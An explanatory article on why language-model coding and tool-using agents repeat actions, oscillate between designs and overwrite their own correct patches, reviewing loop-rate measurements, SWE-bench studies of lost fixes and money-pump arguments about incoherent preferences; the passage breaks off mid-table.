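# Looping, reversal and undone work in language-model agents

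## What is a language-model agent, and what counts as looping or undone work?

A language-model agent is a program that carries out a task by calling a language model repeatedly. At each call, the model writes an action, such as a command to run or an edit to a file. The program runs the action, gives the model the result and calls it again. People use such agents to repair software, search the web and analyse data, and a single task can take hundreds of actions. Over that many steps, agents sometimes waste their own work. They repeat a search whose answer they already have, switch back and forth between two approaches to a problem, delete a correct fix, or reopen a question they had settled.

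An agent that loops or undoes its own work looks indecisive from outside. Decision theory has a stricter concept that might apply, called *sequential incoherence*. An agent is sequentially incoherent when its preferences conflict in a way that leads it to make a series of choices that is worse, by its own standards, than another series it could have chosen. Such an agent can end up worse off even if no one exploits it. But more mundane causes could produce the same behaviour, and telling these explanations apart requires some knowledge of what happens at each step.

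### The agent loop

The program around the model is the *harness*, sometimes called the "scaffold". *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the harness in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. *Context Compaction Theory* (Tirmazi, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Code, Gemini CLI and most other popular agents have the same core design as Codex's harness.

The harness first assembles the *context*, a text containing standing instructions, descriptions of the tools that the model may call, the user's request, and the record of everything done so far. The model reads the context and writes either a final answer or a tool call, which is a structured request to run something. The harness runs the call in the *environment* (the files, command line, and websites the agent can reach). It then appends the call and its output, known as the *observation*, to the context and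 sends the longer text back to the model. The loop ends when the model writes a message with no tool call.

Tirmazi and colleagues give an example in which a user asks Codex to fix a type error in main.py. The model first calls for the file's contents, and the harness appends them to the model's context. The model then writes a patch for line 42, and the harness appends a confirmation. Next, the model calls for a test run, and the harness appends the long output.

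Gumaan (2026), in *Feedback That Backfires*, puts one turn of the loop into symbols:

$$a_t \sim \pi(\cdot \mid C_t), \qquad C_{t+1} = C_t \oplus (a_t, o_t)$$

The subscript $t$ numbers the steps. $C_t$ is the context at step $t$, $a_t$ is the action the model writes at that step, and $o_t$ is the observation that comes back. The *policy* $\pi$ is the model treated as a rule that gives every possible action a probability in a given context, and the sign $\sim$ means that the action is sampled from those probabilities. The sign $\oplus$ means "append at the end". The *trajectory* is the whole sequence of actions and observations in one run.

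The first formula conditions only on $C_t$ because the model carries no memory from one call to the next. Bolin explains that Codex keeps its requests stateless, so each one includes the whole history, and between compactions the old prompt is an exact prefix of the new one. If an agent at step 40 follows the plan it wrote at step 10, the model has made the same decision again from a text that includes the plan. The reasons behind the plan can affect that decision only if the text includes them too. Codex does send the model's earlier reasoning back along with its tool calls, but a harness that left it out would give the model its past actions without the reasons for them.

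The environment, by contrast, keeps its state. An edit stays in the file whatever happens to the context, so the agent's record of its work can differ from what it did.

### Temperature, the context window and compaction

A language model writes in *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. For each position, it computes a score $z_i$ for every token $i$ in its vocabulary. The *sampling temperature* $T$ controls how those scores become probabilities, with $p_i$ proportional to $\exp(z_i/T)$. A low temperature puts nearly all the probability on the top-scoring token, and a high one spreads it across more tokens. At temperature zero, the program always takes the top token, which is called greedy decoding. The same context then yields the same action, except when small numerical differences on the server change the result.

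At a higher temperature, an agent can answer the same question differently at two moments because of random sampling alone. Gumaan points out that at temperature zero, a policy that meets an identical context again must write the same action. The temperature setting therefore affects how an experiment's results can be interpreted. In *DeLoop*, Chen, Singh and colleagues (2026) ran their main agent with greedy decoding, so sampling noise cannot explain the loops they recorded in it.

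Every model also has a *context window*, a maximum number of tokens it can take in one call. A long run will outgrow it. In practice trouble starts sooner, because the quality of a model's reasoning falls as its input grows, an effect that practitioners call context rot. Harnesses respond with *compaction*: they replace older history with a shorter text, usually a summary that a language model writes. Codex does this once the token count passes a threshold. The harness in *DeLoop* keeps the instructions, the task and the six latest messages, and puts a summary in place of everything between. With compaction the second formula becomes

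$$C_{t+1} = K\big(C_t \oplus (a_t, o_t)\big)$$

where $K$ leaves a short context alone and shortens a long one.

The harness can keep the full history on disk, but the model does not get it back. Tirmazi and colleagues calculate that summarising an 800,000-token history afresh with Claude Fable 5, at 100,000 tokens of summary, would cost $13 and take about 26 minutes of writing time for one query. Deployed agents therefore carry the compacted text forward, and each later summary builds on the one before. A detail that drops out of one summary stays out unless the agent looks it up again in the environment, and an outside observer would find that second look-up hard to tell from a pointless repeat.

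### Five behaviours and their harmless doubles

An **exact repeat** is a tool call that the agent makes again with the same arguments and that returns the same observation. Chen and colleagues give an example from an agent built on Qwen3-8B, a small open model, whose task was to count clusters of online servers on a grid. The agent called a search for the next unvisited server and got back the cell at row 3, column 0. Later it made the same search twice more and got the same cell twice more, because it had not yet marked that server as visited. Their formal rule gives each step a signature

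$$x_t = (\kappa(a_t), o_t)$$

where $\kappa$ irons out differences of spacing and argument order, and step $t$ is a repeat if $x_t = x_i$ for some earlier step $i$. The *loop rate* is the share of runs with at least one such step.

The rule does not count a repeated call that returns a new observation, so it usually ignores an agent that reruns a test after changing the code, as it should. But if the test fails with exactly the same message, the rule counts a repeat, even though the agent has just learned that its change did not help. The rule handles polling worse. Suppose an agent keeps asking a build server whether a job has finished, and reads "running" nine times and then "done". Eight of those calls are exact repeats, even though waiting was the right thing to do. The claim that an exact repeat adds no information is safe only when the environment does not change between the two calls.

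Harness designers define a loop differently. OpenHands' *Agent Stuck Detector*, the documentation for a tool in an open-source coding harness, sets the threshold at four identical pairs of action and observation. The detector also compares the thought the model wrote with each call, so the same command with a new stated reason is not a match. OpenClaw's *Tool-loop detection* describes a separate detector for tools meant to be polled, and a guard that never stops a run while the results are changing. In OpenRouter's *Doom loop detection*, a repeat counts only if the model has already seen the earlier result, so five identical calls in a single turn count as one. Loop counts from different detectors are not comparable without checking these rules.

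Even when a call is a true exact repeat, the repetition alone is not enough to tell why the agent made it. *Same Context, Different Agents* (2026) found that, among agents that answer questions from data, some repeated a call to check a result they still had in context, while others did so to recover information that a rewrite of the context had removed.

**Oscillation** is movement back and forth between two or more approaches. A program can detect it at the level of single calls. OpenHands, for example, checks for two action-observation pairs that alternate for six cycles or more. Larger swings are harder to detect by comparing strings, as when an agent installs version 1 of a library, hits a conflict, installs version 2, hits another conflict and goes back to version 1. Deliberate backtracking can leave the same trace if the agent tries version 2 to find out whether the library is to blame,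 learns that it is not, and returns to version 1. It differs from oscillation because the detour produced information relevant to the choice.

**Reversion** means that the agent undoes or overwrites its own earlier edit. Kim, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Coherence Collapse*, describe a case in Django, a widely used web framework, where the task was to attach a length check to a text field only if the field has a maximum length. At turn 34 the agent, which ran on the open model Qwen3-32B, wrote a patch identical to the human developers' reference fix, which passes the full test suite. Fourteen steps later the agent made the same fix again, but this time it replaced a larger block of the surrounding code and deleted a neighbouring line that the field needed. The final submission contained no working change to the source. Many reversions are useful, as when a programmer removes a temporary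 print statement or withdraws an edit that a test has shown to be wrong.

A **reopened subgoal** is a part of the task that the agent had settled but later treats as open. *Slipstream* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2026) reports an example from a real coding run. The user wanted calls to a certain function removed from a file a.py and kept in b.py. The agent had finished a.py, and its context recorded that b.py should stay as it was. Compaction then turned this into an instruction to remove the function everywhere. The agent did so, and the tests failed. Reopening a settled point makes sense when there is new information, such as a failing test that traces back to it or a change in the user's request.

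In a **token-level loop**, the model repeats the same text within one output, such as "Let me check the file once more", until it reaches the length limit. OpenRouter lists a phrase repeating at the end of a response separately from repeated tool calls, which is sensible because no action runs during a token-level loop and no observation arrives that could change the model's course. Some outputs are repetitive because the task requires it. For example, a file of test data may need two hundred identical rows. In a **decision-level cycle**, the agent makes separate decisions, each after a fresh observation, that return it to a state it had left.

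"State" here has to mean the state of the work, such as the contents of the files. As long as the harness only appends to the context, the context grows at every step, so the agent never faces exactly the same decision twice. When the agent returns to an old design, it may well know more than it did the first time, so the return alone isn't proof of anything about its preferences.

### The date parser

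In an invented example, a coding agent has to repair a program that reads delivery dates. The program's date parser accepts 2026-03-07 but crashes on 7.3.2026. Design A patches the parser to accept the dotted form too. Design B leaves the parser strict and normalises the input, rewriting every dotted date into the standard form before it reaches the parser.

The agent has finished A by step 10, and the crash is gone. At step 14 it writes that a parser ought to be strict, removes A and starts on B. At step 30 it writes that B spreads a small fix over too many files, deletes B and restores A exactly. It has taken twenty more steps to return to the code it had at step 10. If A was good enough at step 30, stopping at step 10 would have produced the same fix in a third of the steps.

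Real runs are usually messier. Kim and colleagues describe a GPT-5 agent that also had to repair date parsing, specifically Django's handling of two-digit years. The old code placed every year below 70 in the 2000s and the rest in the 1900s, and the reference fix makes that cut-off move with the current year. The agent found the right file and edited the right lines at turn 22, then reworked its own edit at turn 28. Its edits at turns 34 and 42 failed because its earlier changes had removed the text it was trying to replace. It then abandoned the file, and its final patch changed only an unrelated part of Django.

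The invented agent could return to A for several reasons. Its preferences may shift with the context, so that it notices the faults of whichever design is currently in the files and prefers the other. It may copy A from the history, since language models tend to repeat text in their context. Compaction may have removed the note on why A had to be replaced. The agent may rate the two designs about equal, so that its choice varies randomly each time the question comes up. Or the requirements may contradict each other. If the task demands both a strict parser and no changes to the rest of the program, each design breaks one rule, and the agent may switch designs each time it tries to fix the violation.

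The sequence A, B, A by itself is consistent with all of these. To tell them apart, an experimenter has to change one thing and rerun the agent: delete the record of A, set the temperature to zero, or drop one of the two requirements.

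## How often do agents repeat actions they have already taken?

The most direct measurements come from CodeGym, a benchmark that turns ordinary programming problems into tasks that an agent solves by calling tools. Chen and colleagues gave 300 of these tasks to an agent built on Qwen3-8B. The agent had up to 30 turns per task, with the whole history in its context. It exactly repeated an earlier action at least once in 29.0% of the runs.

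Only 6.6% of all the actions this agent took were exact repeats, which the loop rate alone does not show. Since a run lasted about 12 steps, a run that looped contained roughly three repeats. Repeats were more common later in a run, rising from 2.3% of the first five steps to 13.9% of steps 16 to 20 among the runs that got that far.

Other models had loop rates in the same range with the full history: 33.3% for Qwen3-14B, 26.0% for Qwen3-32B and 44.0% for Llama-3.1-8B. Among Google's commercial Gemini models, the rate ranged from 21.3% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 40.0% for Gemini 3.1 Flash. Compaction raises most of these rates. Exact repetition is therefore not limited to small open models, but CodeGym's tasks are short and artificial, so its rates cannot be used to estimate how often a frontier agent loops when working on a real codebase.

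Looping rates vary widely on other kinds of task. Qwen3-8B looped on 22.4% of 830 queries in BrowseComp-Plus, a test of web research. It looped in 73.7% of runs on AppWorld, where an agent operates simulated everyday apps, and in 96.5% on ScienceWorld, a text simulation of school science experiments. But it solved only 7.0% of the AppWorld tasks and 3.5% of the ScienceWorld tasks, so those two looping rates are for a model working on tasks that were mostly too hard for it.

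The measured loop rate also varies with the harness. On the same 134 simulated household games, Qwen3-8B had a loop rate of 55.2% in one harness and 79.0% in another. Each harness had its own rule for detecting repeats, so part of the gap may come from how repeats were counted. The agent won 43.9% of games in the harness with the higher loop rate and 37.3% in the other.

### Looping runs fail more often

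Chen and colleagues compared the failure rates of looping and loop-free runs for six models. All the runs used harnesses that compacted the history.

| Model | Looping runs that failed | Loop-free runs that failed |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 84.9% | 67.7% |
| Qwen3-14B | 70.8% | 47.7% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 61.1% | 36.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash | 51.3% | 23.9% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 41.4% | 12.8% |
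| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 47.6% | 11.7% |
| Average | 59.5% | 33.4% |

The gap is large and has the same direction in every model. Loops could make agents fail, for instance by using up their turns, but hard tasks could also produce both the loops and the failures.

Differences in task difficulty can produce a large gap in failure rates between looping and loop-free runs, even when looping has no effect on failure. Suppose an agent attempts 100 easy tasks and 100 hard ones, and looping and failure are unrelated within each group. On easy tasks it loops 10% of the time and fails 10% of the time, so 1 of the 10 looping runs fails, as do 9 of the 90 others. On hard tasks both rates are 70%, so 49 of the 70 looping runs fail, as do 21 of the 30 others. Overall, 50 of the 80 looping runs fail (62.5%), compared with 30 of the 120 loop-free runs (25%). This gap is larger than the one Chen and colleagues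 measured.

Their data show signs of this kind of mixing. In one experiment, Gemini 3.1 Pro's runs grew long enough to trigger compaction on 139 of the 300 tasks. With its full history, the same model looped on 33.1% of those tasks. Its overall rate was 21.3%, which implies a rate of about 11% on the other 161. So some tasks are more prone to loops whether or not the harness compacts anything. Looping runs of Qwen3-8B also took 10.5 more actions than loop-free ones, and only 6.5 of those were repeats. The other four were new actions, as one would expect if the tasks needed more work.

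Experiments that remove loops give mixed evidence on whether loops do harm. When the harness blocked repeated calls, Qwen3-8B kept proposing them and still solved about 25% of the tasks, as before. Training that made models loop far less barely changed Qwen3-8B's success rate but raised that of Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-32B by about 7 points. These gains are some evidence that loops do harm, but the training also made the agents finish much sooner, so the reduction in looping may not be the only cause.

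### Why a long run is an ambiguous sign

A fairer comparison would hold the task fixed. In *Beyond Resolution Rates*, Mehtiyev and Assunção (2026) did this for run length, but not for repeated actions. They collected 9,374 trajectories from 19 coding agents on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real bugs from open-source Python projects. Nearly every agent had attempted every bug once, which let them make the comparison in two ways.

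For all 19 agents, failed runs were longer than the same agent's successful runs, by between 14.0% and 111.9%. But when runs were compared bug by bug, using the 416 bugs that some agents had fixed and others had not, the successful runs were longer, averaging 44.0 steps against 39.6. This held for 263 of the 416 bugs.

The result reverses because each agent fails mostly on hard bugs, which take every agent more steps, so its failed runs are longer. Comparing agents on the same bug removes that effect and leaves the differences between agents. The more successful agents tended to read more code before their first edit and to spend more of the run on testing, which takes steps. The second comparison also has a weakness, because it compares strong agents with weak ones. Still, the two results together show that a run may be long because the task is hard, the agent is lost or the agent is careful.

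Runs of similar length can also contain very different actions. On the same one-line bug, an agent using Claude 4 Sonnet took 37 actions and one using GPT-4 took 36. The Claude agent edited the source once, tested the edit several times and succeeded. The GPT-4 agent edited the code repeatedly, produced 28 syntax errors and never ran the project's tests. On another bug, two agents each took 32 steps and fell into a cycle of patching and failing. The one that had started by reading the code got out of the cycle and passed its test, while the other never did.

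Like Mehtiyev and Assunção's first comparison, the table of failure rates above holds the model fixed and varies the tasks. For Qwen3-8B, each of the 1,500 runs was on a different task. The gap might shrink or disappear if we compared runs on the same task. A reversal seems less likely than it was for length, because a careful agent has good reasons to take more steps but few reasons to ask a question whose answer it already has.

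### Repeats in coding runs

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Process-Centric Analysis of Agentic Software Systems*, counted repeated actions in 4,000 runs on the same 500 bugs. They paired two harnesses, SWE-agent and OpenHands, with four models: DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-R1, Devstral-small and Claude Sonnet 4. Their method, Graphectory, turns each run into a graph. Each distinct action (a command with its arguments) is a node, and each step adds an arrow from one action to the next. When the agent repeats an earlier action, the arrow leads back to an existing node and the *loop count* goes up by one. This count is looser than a count of exact repeats because it doesn't take the observation into account, so rerunning a test after fixing the code also adds to it.

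Runs that failed to fix the bug had larger graphs with more arrows leading back. The differences between successful and failed runs were mostly statistically significant, except when the agent ran on Claude Sonnet 4. That model kept testing after it had found a working patch, so its successful runs were also long and had many returns. Most of the graph measures also rose with human annotators' estimates of how long the fix would take, which is another reason to suspect that task difficulty explains the link between repetition and failure.

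Repeated actions can add a few steps to a run or continue until the budget runs out. Two SWE-agent runs on the same Django bug ended in nearly the same correct patch. The agent using Devstral-small repeated a failed edit, reopened the file and took 15 steps, while the agent using DeepSeek-V3 edited once and finished in nine. In a different run, the Devstral agent made 183 failed edits to a single file and stopped only because it reached its spending limit.

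Whether an agent gets stuck depends partly on chance. Before testing a remedy, Liu and colleagues took 153 SWE-agent runs with problems such as cycling or stagnation and ran each task three more times. The problem recurred in at least two of the three reruns for only 86 of the 153. A loop count from one run per task is therefore a noisy measure of how prone an agent is to loop on that task.

### Repetition as a labelled failure

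Both of these counts come from comparing strings. Cemri, Pan and colleagues used a different method in 2025 for the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy (MAST), which covers systems where several agents work together. According to *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026), MAST sorts 1,642 traces from seven frameworks into 14 failure modes, with a language model assigning the labels. One of the modes is *step repetition*. A model that reads the whole trace can recognise a repeated step even when the wording changes, but the count then depends on the model's judgement of which steps are the same and which repeats are unnecessary.

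*Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) notes that the agents in MAST's systems shared a workspace and an orchestrator, the component that coordinates the work. It argues that step repetition does not arise as a team failure when each agent keeps its own context. That may be right about teams, but a single agent with its own context can still repeat itself, as happened in the CodeGym runs.

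In *Think Locally, Explain Globally*, Jha, Arora and colleagues (2026) applied MAST to single agents that diagnose faults in computer services from logs and alerts. They list tool repetition among the frequent failures, along with abandoned plans and syntax errors. According to the paper, these failures take up context that the agent could have used to examine more of the system, so it is more likely to miss the evidence it needs.

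### What the counts miss

Chen and colleagues also counted four patterns besides the exact repeat in the full-history runs of Qwen3-8B. The last column gives the odds of failure for runs with the pattern divided by the odds for runs without it, so a figure above 1 means runs with the pattern failed more often.

| Pattern | Runs with at least one | Share of actions | Odds ratio for failure |
|---|---|---|---|
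| Exact repeat | 28.6% | 6.6% | 1.62 |
| Same call, new observation | 30.0% | 8.9% | 2.00 |
| Near-repeat (same tool, different arguments, with the same observation or only a small change to the arguments) | 75.7% | 46.7% | 0.68 |
| Observation already in context from a different call | 52.3% | 21.1% | 0.69 |
| Arguments switched from A to B and back within three calls | 3.3% | 0.4% | 3.10 |

Near-repeats make up almost half of all actions, and they are more common in runs that succeed. This makes sense on tasks where an agent must inspect grid cells one at a time, since each call is nearly the same as the last. A detector that treated near-repeats as loops would flag a lot of ordinary work.

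Repeating a call that returns something new (the second row) is more strongly associated with failure than repeating one that returns nothing new. This fits poorly with the idea that exact repeats cause failure by wasting steps. A shared cause, such as a hard task that forces the agent to keep checking, would fit both rows better. A detector that ignored observations, as Graphectory's loop count does, would flag 15.5% of this agent's actions, and more than half of those had returned something new.

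Many repeated actions are justified. Liu and colleagues used automatic rules to flag possible inefficiencies in a sample of 600 coding runs, then read the flagged runs by hand. They judged some of the flagged searching and editing patterns to be real waste, such as opening the same file again and again, but they found no real waste in the testing phase.

The strict rule can also miss real repeats, because it requires the two observations to match byte for byte. Python's usual test runner prints how long the tests took, so a repeated run that shows nothing new will normally count as different. When Chen and colleagues loosened their rule to accept observations that were at least 90% similar, the number of repeats from which the agent later recovered rose from 9,403 to 10,265. The effect could be larger in real software work, where tools print timestamps and file paths that CodeGym's short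 answers lack.

Oscillation is the hardest to count. The A–B–A row includes only arguments that switch and switch back within three calls, and its odds ratio, the highest in the table, is based on very few cases. The row would miss the agent with the date parser, which took twenty steps to go from design A to design B and back. If that agent restored A with a version-control command instead of retyping the patch, no edit would match an earlier one. Liu and colleagues come closer to counting oscillation by labelling each action as locating the bug, patching or validating. On hard bugs that the Devstral agent in SWE-agent failed to fix, the typical sequence ended in four rounds of patching and validating. But those labels don't distinguish an agent that tried four new ideas from one that tried two ideas twice.

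## How often do coding agents undo or destroy their own correct work?

Loop counts measure wasted steps, but they don't show whether an agent had working code and then lost it. Finding that out requires testing the code as it stood throughout the run. *Termination Lag* (Cim, Topcu and Kandemir, 2026) does this for agents working on real software bugs. The researchers saved each agent's patch (the difference between the original code and the agent's current version) after every step, and later ran the benchmark's official tests, which the agents never saw, on every distinct version.

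The table covers only runs that had a correct patch at some point. GPT-6 Luna is a commercial OpenAI model, and the other three are open models. SWE-bench Multilingual tests bug fixing in nine programming languages, and SWE-bench Pro has harder tasks.

| Model and benchmark | Kept the correct patch | Broke it, then repaired it | Broke it and failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder, Verified | 96% | 3% | 1% |
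| Qwen3-Coder, Multilingual | 82% | 10% | 8% |
| Laguna-XS.2, Verified | 84% | 11% | 5% |
| Laguna-XS.2, Multilingual | 61% | 31% | 8% |
| GPT-6 Luna, Verified | 88% | 8% | 4% |
| Seed-OSS, Pro | 79% | 17% | 4% |

Most agents that write a correct fix keep it, and few lose it for good. Temporary losses are more common, but some are probably harmless. For example, an agent that rewrites a function in two edits may leave it broken in between, or it may briefly remove its fix to confirm that the bug comes back. Each agent attempted each task only once, and Seed-OSS solved few tasks, so small differences between rows mean little.

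### Failures after the agent has found the right code

Kim and colleagues examined how far each failed run had got. They collected 16,758 trajectories from seven models in three harnesses: SWE-agent, OpenHands and LiveSWEAgent, which gives the model only a command line. The tasks came from SWE-bench Verified and from PolyBench Verified, a set of 382 bugs in Python, Java, JavaScript and TypeScript.

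They compared each run with the reference patch at three stages, using a measure called *recall*:

$$R = \frac{|\text{items in the reference patch that the agent reached}|}{|\text{items in the reference patch}|}$$

Search recall is the share of the reference patch's changed files that the agent opens. Read recall is the share of the patch's changed functions whose code the agent views, and edit recall is the share of the changed functions that the agent edits. If the reference patch changes two functions and the agent edits one of them, its edit recall is 0.5.

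A failed run with a recall below 0.5 at some stage counts as a failure of that stage. In the remaining failures, the agent edited the right functions but still submitted a wrong patch. These made up 914 of the 1,607 failed SWE-agent runs on SWE-bench Verified that Kim and colleagues could analyse (56.9%). The share was 68.1% for GPT-5. On PolyBench it averaged 19.3%, mostly because agents more often failed to open the right files or view the right functions. An agent cannot destroy a good fix in code it never found, so destroyed fixes can explain at most a minority of the PolyBench failures.

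Kim and colleagues then sorted the 914 failures by three measures: how many of the lines the reference patch deletes appear in the agent's edits, how many of the tokens the patch adds appear in those edits, and how often the agent tried to edit the right files.

| Type of failure | Runs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Confused thrashing: at least three attempted edits to the right file, none of which survives | 266 | 29.1% |
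| Near-correct corrupted: an edit close to the reference patch, which a later edit overwrites or spoils | 97 | 10.6% |
| Right place, wrong logic | 302 | 33.0% |
| Right file, wrong function | 161 | 17.6% |
| Incomplete fix | 72 | 7.9% |
| No edit to the right file | 16 | 1.8% |

They call the first two types *coherence collapse*. Together these account for 39.7% of the 914 failures and 22.6% of all failed SWE-agent runs. The seven models made 3,500 runs in this harness, so about one run in ten got the label. Among the 914 failures, coherence collapse made up 48.5% of Qwen3-32B's, the highest share of any model, and 33.3% of GPT-5's. That is about 37 of GPT-5's 500 runs.

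### Five correct patches that agents lost

Kim and colleagues compared the 97 "near-correct" patches with the reference line by line. Five matched it exactly, apart from details such as spacing, 25 were close, 66 matched in part and one was different. The five exact matches all passed the official tests when resubmitted. They are the clearest cases of an agent destroying a finished fix, although they are only 0.5% of the 914 failures. Kim and colleagues also use them to argue that a harness should save edits that pass the tests. They could not test the 25 close matches reliably, because their method of rebuilding those patches introduced errors.

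One of the five is the earlier Django example, in which an agent on Qwen3-32B completed a fix to a length check and then broke it by making the same change again. The agent used SWE-agent's editing tool, which replaces a block of old text with a block of new text. In the second edit, the old block included a line that stores the field's collation, the rule a database uses to sort and compare text. The new block omitted this line, which broke the field. The final patch contained only a script that the agent had written to reproduce the bug.

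A second example in the study, from the plotting library Matplotlib, is weaker evidence of lost work. The reference patch changes an import and a type check so that legends work on subfigures. An agent running GPT-5 made the import change at turn 48. At turn 70 it changed the type check, but it also altered how the legend refers to its figure, and the tests failed. Kim and colleagues count this as corruption and say that the import change alone would have been enough. But the reference patch needs both changes, so the agent seems to have had only half a fix at turn 48, not a correct patch that it later destroyed.

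### Does the classification measure lost work?

Token overlap is a poor test of whether code is correct. In the Django example, the condition "is None" shares almost all its tokens with the correct "is not None" but does the opposite. Overlap can also be low for a correct fix that is written differently from the reference. Kim and colleagues found that when several models fixed the same bug, they changed exactly the same functions in 93.7% of cases. This supports using the reference patch to check whether an agent found the right functions, but two correct fixes in the same function can still contain different code.

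By definition, a thrashing run is also one in which none of the agent's edits survives, but the sorting rule, as given in the appendix, doesn't check this. After removing the runs that resemble the reference patch more closely, it labels every remaining run with three or more attempts as thrashing, even if the agent made three wrong edits and kept them all. Failed attempts also count toward the threshold. The GPT-5 agent that had to fix Django's two-digit years made only two successful edits to the right file, but reached the threshold because two more attempts had failed. The 29.1% figure therefore measures how often agents worked repeatedly on the right file without getting close to the reference patch, and it may overstate how often they undid their own edits.

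With small changes to the rule's thresholds, the share of coherence collapse ranges from 36% to 56%. To check the labels, a second author read and labeled 100 of the runs without seeing the rule's output. With three broad classes, the two sets of labels agreed on 90 runs, and Cohen's kappa was 0.80 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). With six categories, kappa fell to 0.68. In all ten disagreements over the broad classes, the second author chose coherence collapse and the rule gave another label, so the rule may miss some cases. But the second author used the same category definitions, so the agreement can't show that those definitions identify lost work.

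Kim and colleagues applied this classification only to SWE-agent runs. On PolyBench, coherence collapse made up 32.3% of 455 failures in which the agent had edited the right functions, and the share ranged from 26.4% for Python to 42.1% for JavaScript. A quirk of one benchmark or language is therefore unlikely to explain the pattern, but the harness could still have an effect. SWE-agent has a command for undoing an edit, but six models called it only 131 times on SWE-bench Verified, compared with more than 20,000 text replacements. If agents reverse their edits in this harness, they mostly do it by overwriting them or by using the command line, where this count would miss it.

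### Long runs and lost fixes

Thrashing rises with run length, from 10.5% of the 914 failures in the shortest quarter of runs to 52.9% in the longest. If agents lost their fixes because a long context degrades a model's reasoning, both kinds of coherence collapse should be more common in longer runs. The rise in thrashing is weak evidence for this explanation, because making three attempts takes time and thrashing itself lengthens a run.

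The near-correct corrupted runs make up about 10–11% of failures in which the agent edited the right functions in every quarter, and their rank correlation with length is 0.001. Kim and colleagues conclude that degradation in long contexts cannot be the only cause of coherence collapse. The result does count against a simple version of the long-context explanation, but it doesn't measure how often agents lose a nearly correct patch once they reach one. If agents in long runs reach such a patch less often but lose it more often when they do, the two effects could cancel and leave the share flat.

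The median gap between the good edit and the bad one was six steps, so in a typical case the record of the good edit should still have been in the context when the agent made the bad one.

### Edits that agents should have undone

Agents also fail to undo edits they no longer need. Mathai, Iyer and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing AI-Generated CodeSlop via Agent Trajectory Minimization*, studied successful patches that still contained speculative changes and abandoned ideas. In one run, a SWE-agent patch for a memory leak in the Linux kernel changed 21 lines over three rounds of editing and testing. Only three lines were necessary, the same three that the human developers had changed. The rest came from failed attempts that the agent had left in place.

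Mathai and colleagues find leftover edits by removing them and rerunning the tests. Their program, TRIM, first tries to remove everything the agent changed between two test runs, then all the changes to one file, and finally each edit individually. It accepts a removal if the tests still pass and the patch gets shorter. On 293 kernel repairs with more than one edit, TRIM shortened the patches by 17.9% to 32.9%, depending on the harness.

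The problem was less widespread on SWE-bench Verified, where the agent ran on Claude Sonnet 4. TRIM left 237 of 327 patches unchanged. Counting only files that already existed in the project, it removed 20.0% of the changed lines overall, and 18 patches became identical to the developers' fix. After TRIM shortened them, 90 patches still passed the benchmark's hidden tests and only three failed, so most of the removed code made no difference that those tests could detect. Some removed lines may still be useful because they guard against cases that no test covers.

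Agents were unreliable at this clean-up. Mathai and colleagues asked agents to shorten finished kernel patches, and in 3.8% to 44.9% of cases, depending on the harness and what they showed the agent, the result was invalid or longer than before. A low rate of reversion can also be a fault. If the agent with the date parser moved from design A to design B without removing A, it would never revert an edit, but its patch would contain two solutions to one problem.

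### Why would an agent overwrite a correct patch?

An agent may overwrite a correct patch because it has changed its mind about the design or does not realise that the patch works, or it may do so by accident. Only a change of mind could directly reveal conflicting preferences, and even then the agent may have learned something that justified the change. The Django run looks partly like an accident, since the task did not require deleting the collation line, but an accidental deletion does not explain why the agent returned to a finished fix.

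There is good evidence that agents often fail to recognise when their work is correct. In *Done, But Still Working*, Yang, Xue and colleagues (2026) asked an agent running on the open model Qwen3.6-27B whether to submit its patch when its own tests first passed. It chose to submit in only 6–7% of 439 cases. In 61–72% of the cases where it carried on, the patch already passed the hidden tests.

About 30% of the runs in which the agent's own tests passed failed the hidden tests, so it had some reason for caution. The extra work usually did no damage, and in one of the two harnesses 80–87% of these runs ended with the patch the agent already had. When Qwen3.6-27B did change its patch after the first passing test, it repaired more patches than it broke, by 12 to 14 per hundred changed. DeepSeek-V4-Flash, another open model, broke about 20 more per hundred than it repaired. An agent can therefore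 lose a correct patch even when its later edits improve its patches on average.

A record of edits rarely shows which explanation applies to a particular run, but the agent's written reasoning can help. In *From Faulty Claims to Incorrect Patches* (2026), researchers searched the reasoning behind incorrect patches for false claims that could have led to the defects. They then replayed each run until just before submission, corrected the claims in a message and asked the agent to revise its patch. A similar experiment could start just before an agent overwrites a correct fix. The agent might have wrongly written that the fix failed a test. If it kept the fix once corrected, a mistaken belief would be enough to explain the loss, without a conflict between its preferences.

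## When does going back and forth show incoherent preferences?

An agent that overwrites working code because it changed its mind may have learned something, or it may have incoherent preferences. Decision theorists use a standard argument, the *money pump*, to show that some preferences are incoherent.

Yudkowsky (2017), in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*, illustrates incoherent preferences with pizza. A customer prefers pineapple to mushroom, onion to pineapple, and mushroom to onion. He is about to receive a slice of mushroom pizza and pays a penny to have pineapple instead. The seller then offers to replace the pineapple with onion, and then the onion with mushroom, both for free. The customer accepts both offers because he prefers each new topping to the one it replaces. He ends up with the slice he started with and one penny less.

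Preferences that go in a circle like this are *cyclic*. They led the customer into what Yudkowsky calls a dominated strategy, meaning another strategy would have been strictly better. He could have refused every swap and kept his penny.

### A pump with no exploiter

The argument holds even without a seller who exploits the customer. Yudkowsky retells an example from Steve Omohundro in which someone prefers Berkeley to San Francisco, San Jose to Berkeley, and San Francisco to San Jose. This person will waste a lot of time and money riding taxis in circles, even if the drivers charge an ordinary fare and don't know where their passenger was yesterday.

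*Implementing Resolute Choice Under Uncertainty* (Jaffray, 1998) defines a money pump as a decision maker paying a fee and ending up in an earlier decision position, with exactly the same choices ahead. Paying can't be part of a good strategy, because refusing would have left the decision maker with the same choices and the fee. This definition doesn't require an exploiter, and an agent that pumps itself, with nobody offering it bad trades, is called *self-pumping*.

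A coding agent uses up steps when it switches designs. Suppose the agent with the date parser has a third option, design C, which replaces the parser with an outside library that accepts only the formats on a list. Each of the three designs then has one fault.

| Design | Is the parser strict? | Files changed | New library? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: patch the parser | No | 1 | No |
| B: rewrite dates before parsing | Yes | 6 | No |
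| C: use an outside library | Yes | 1 | Yes |

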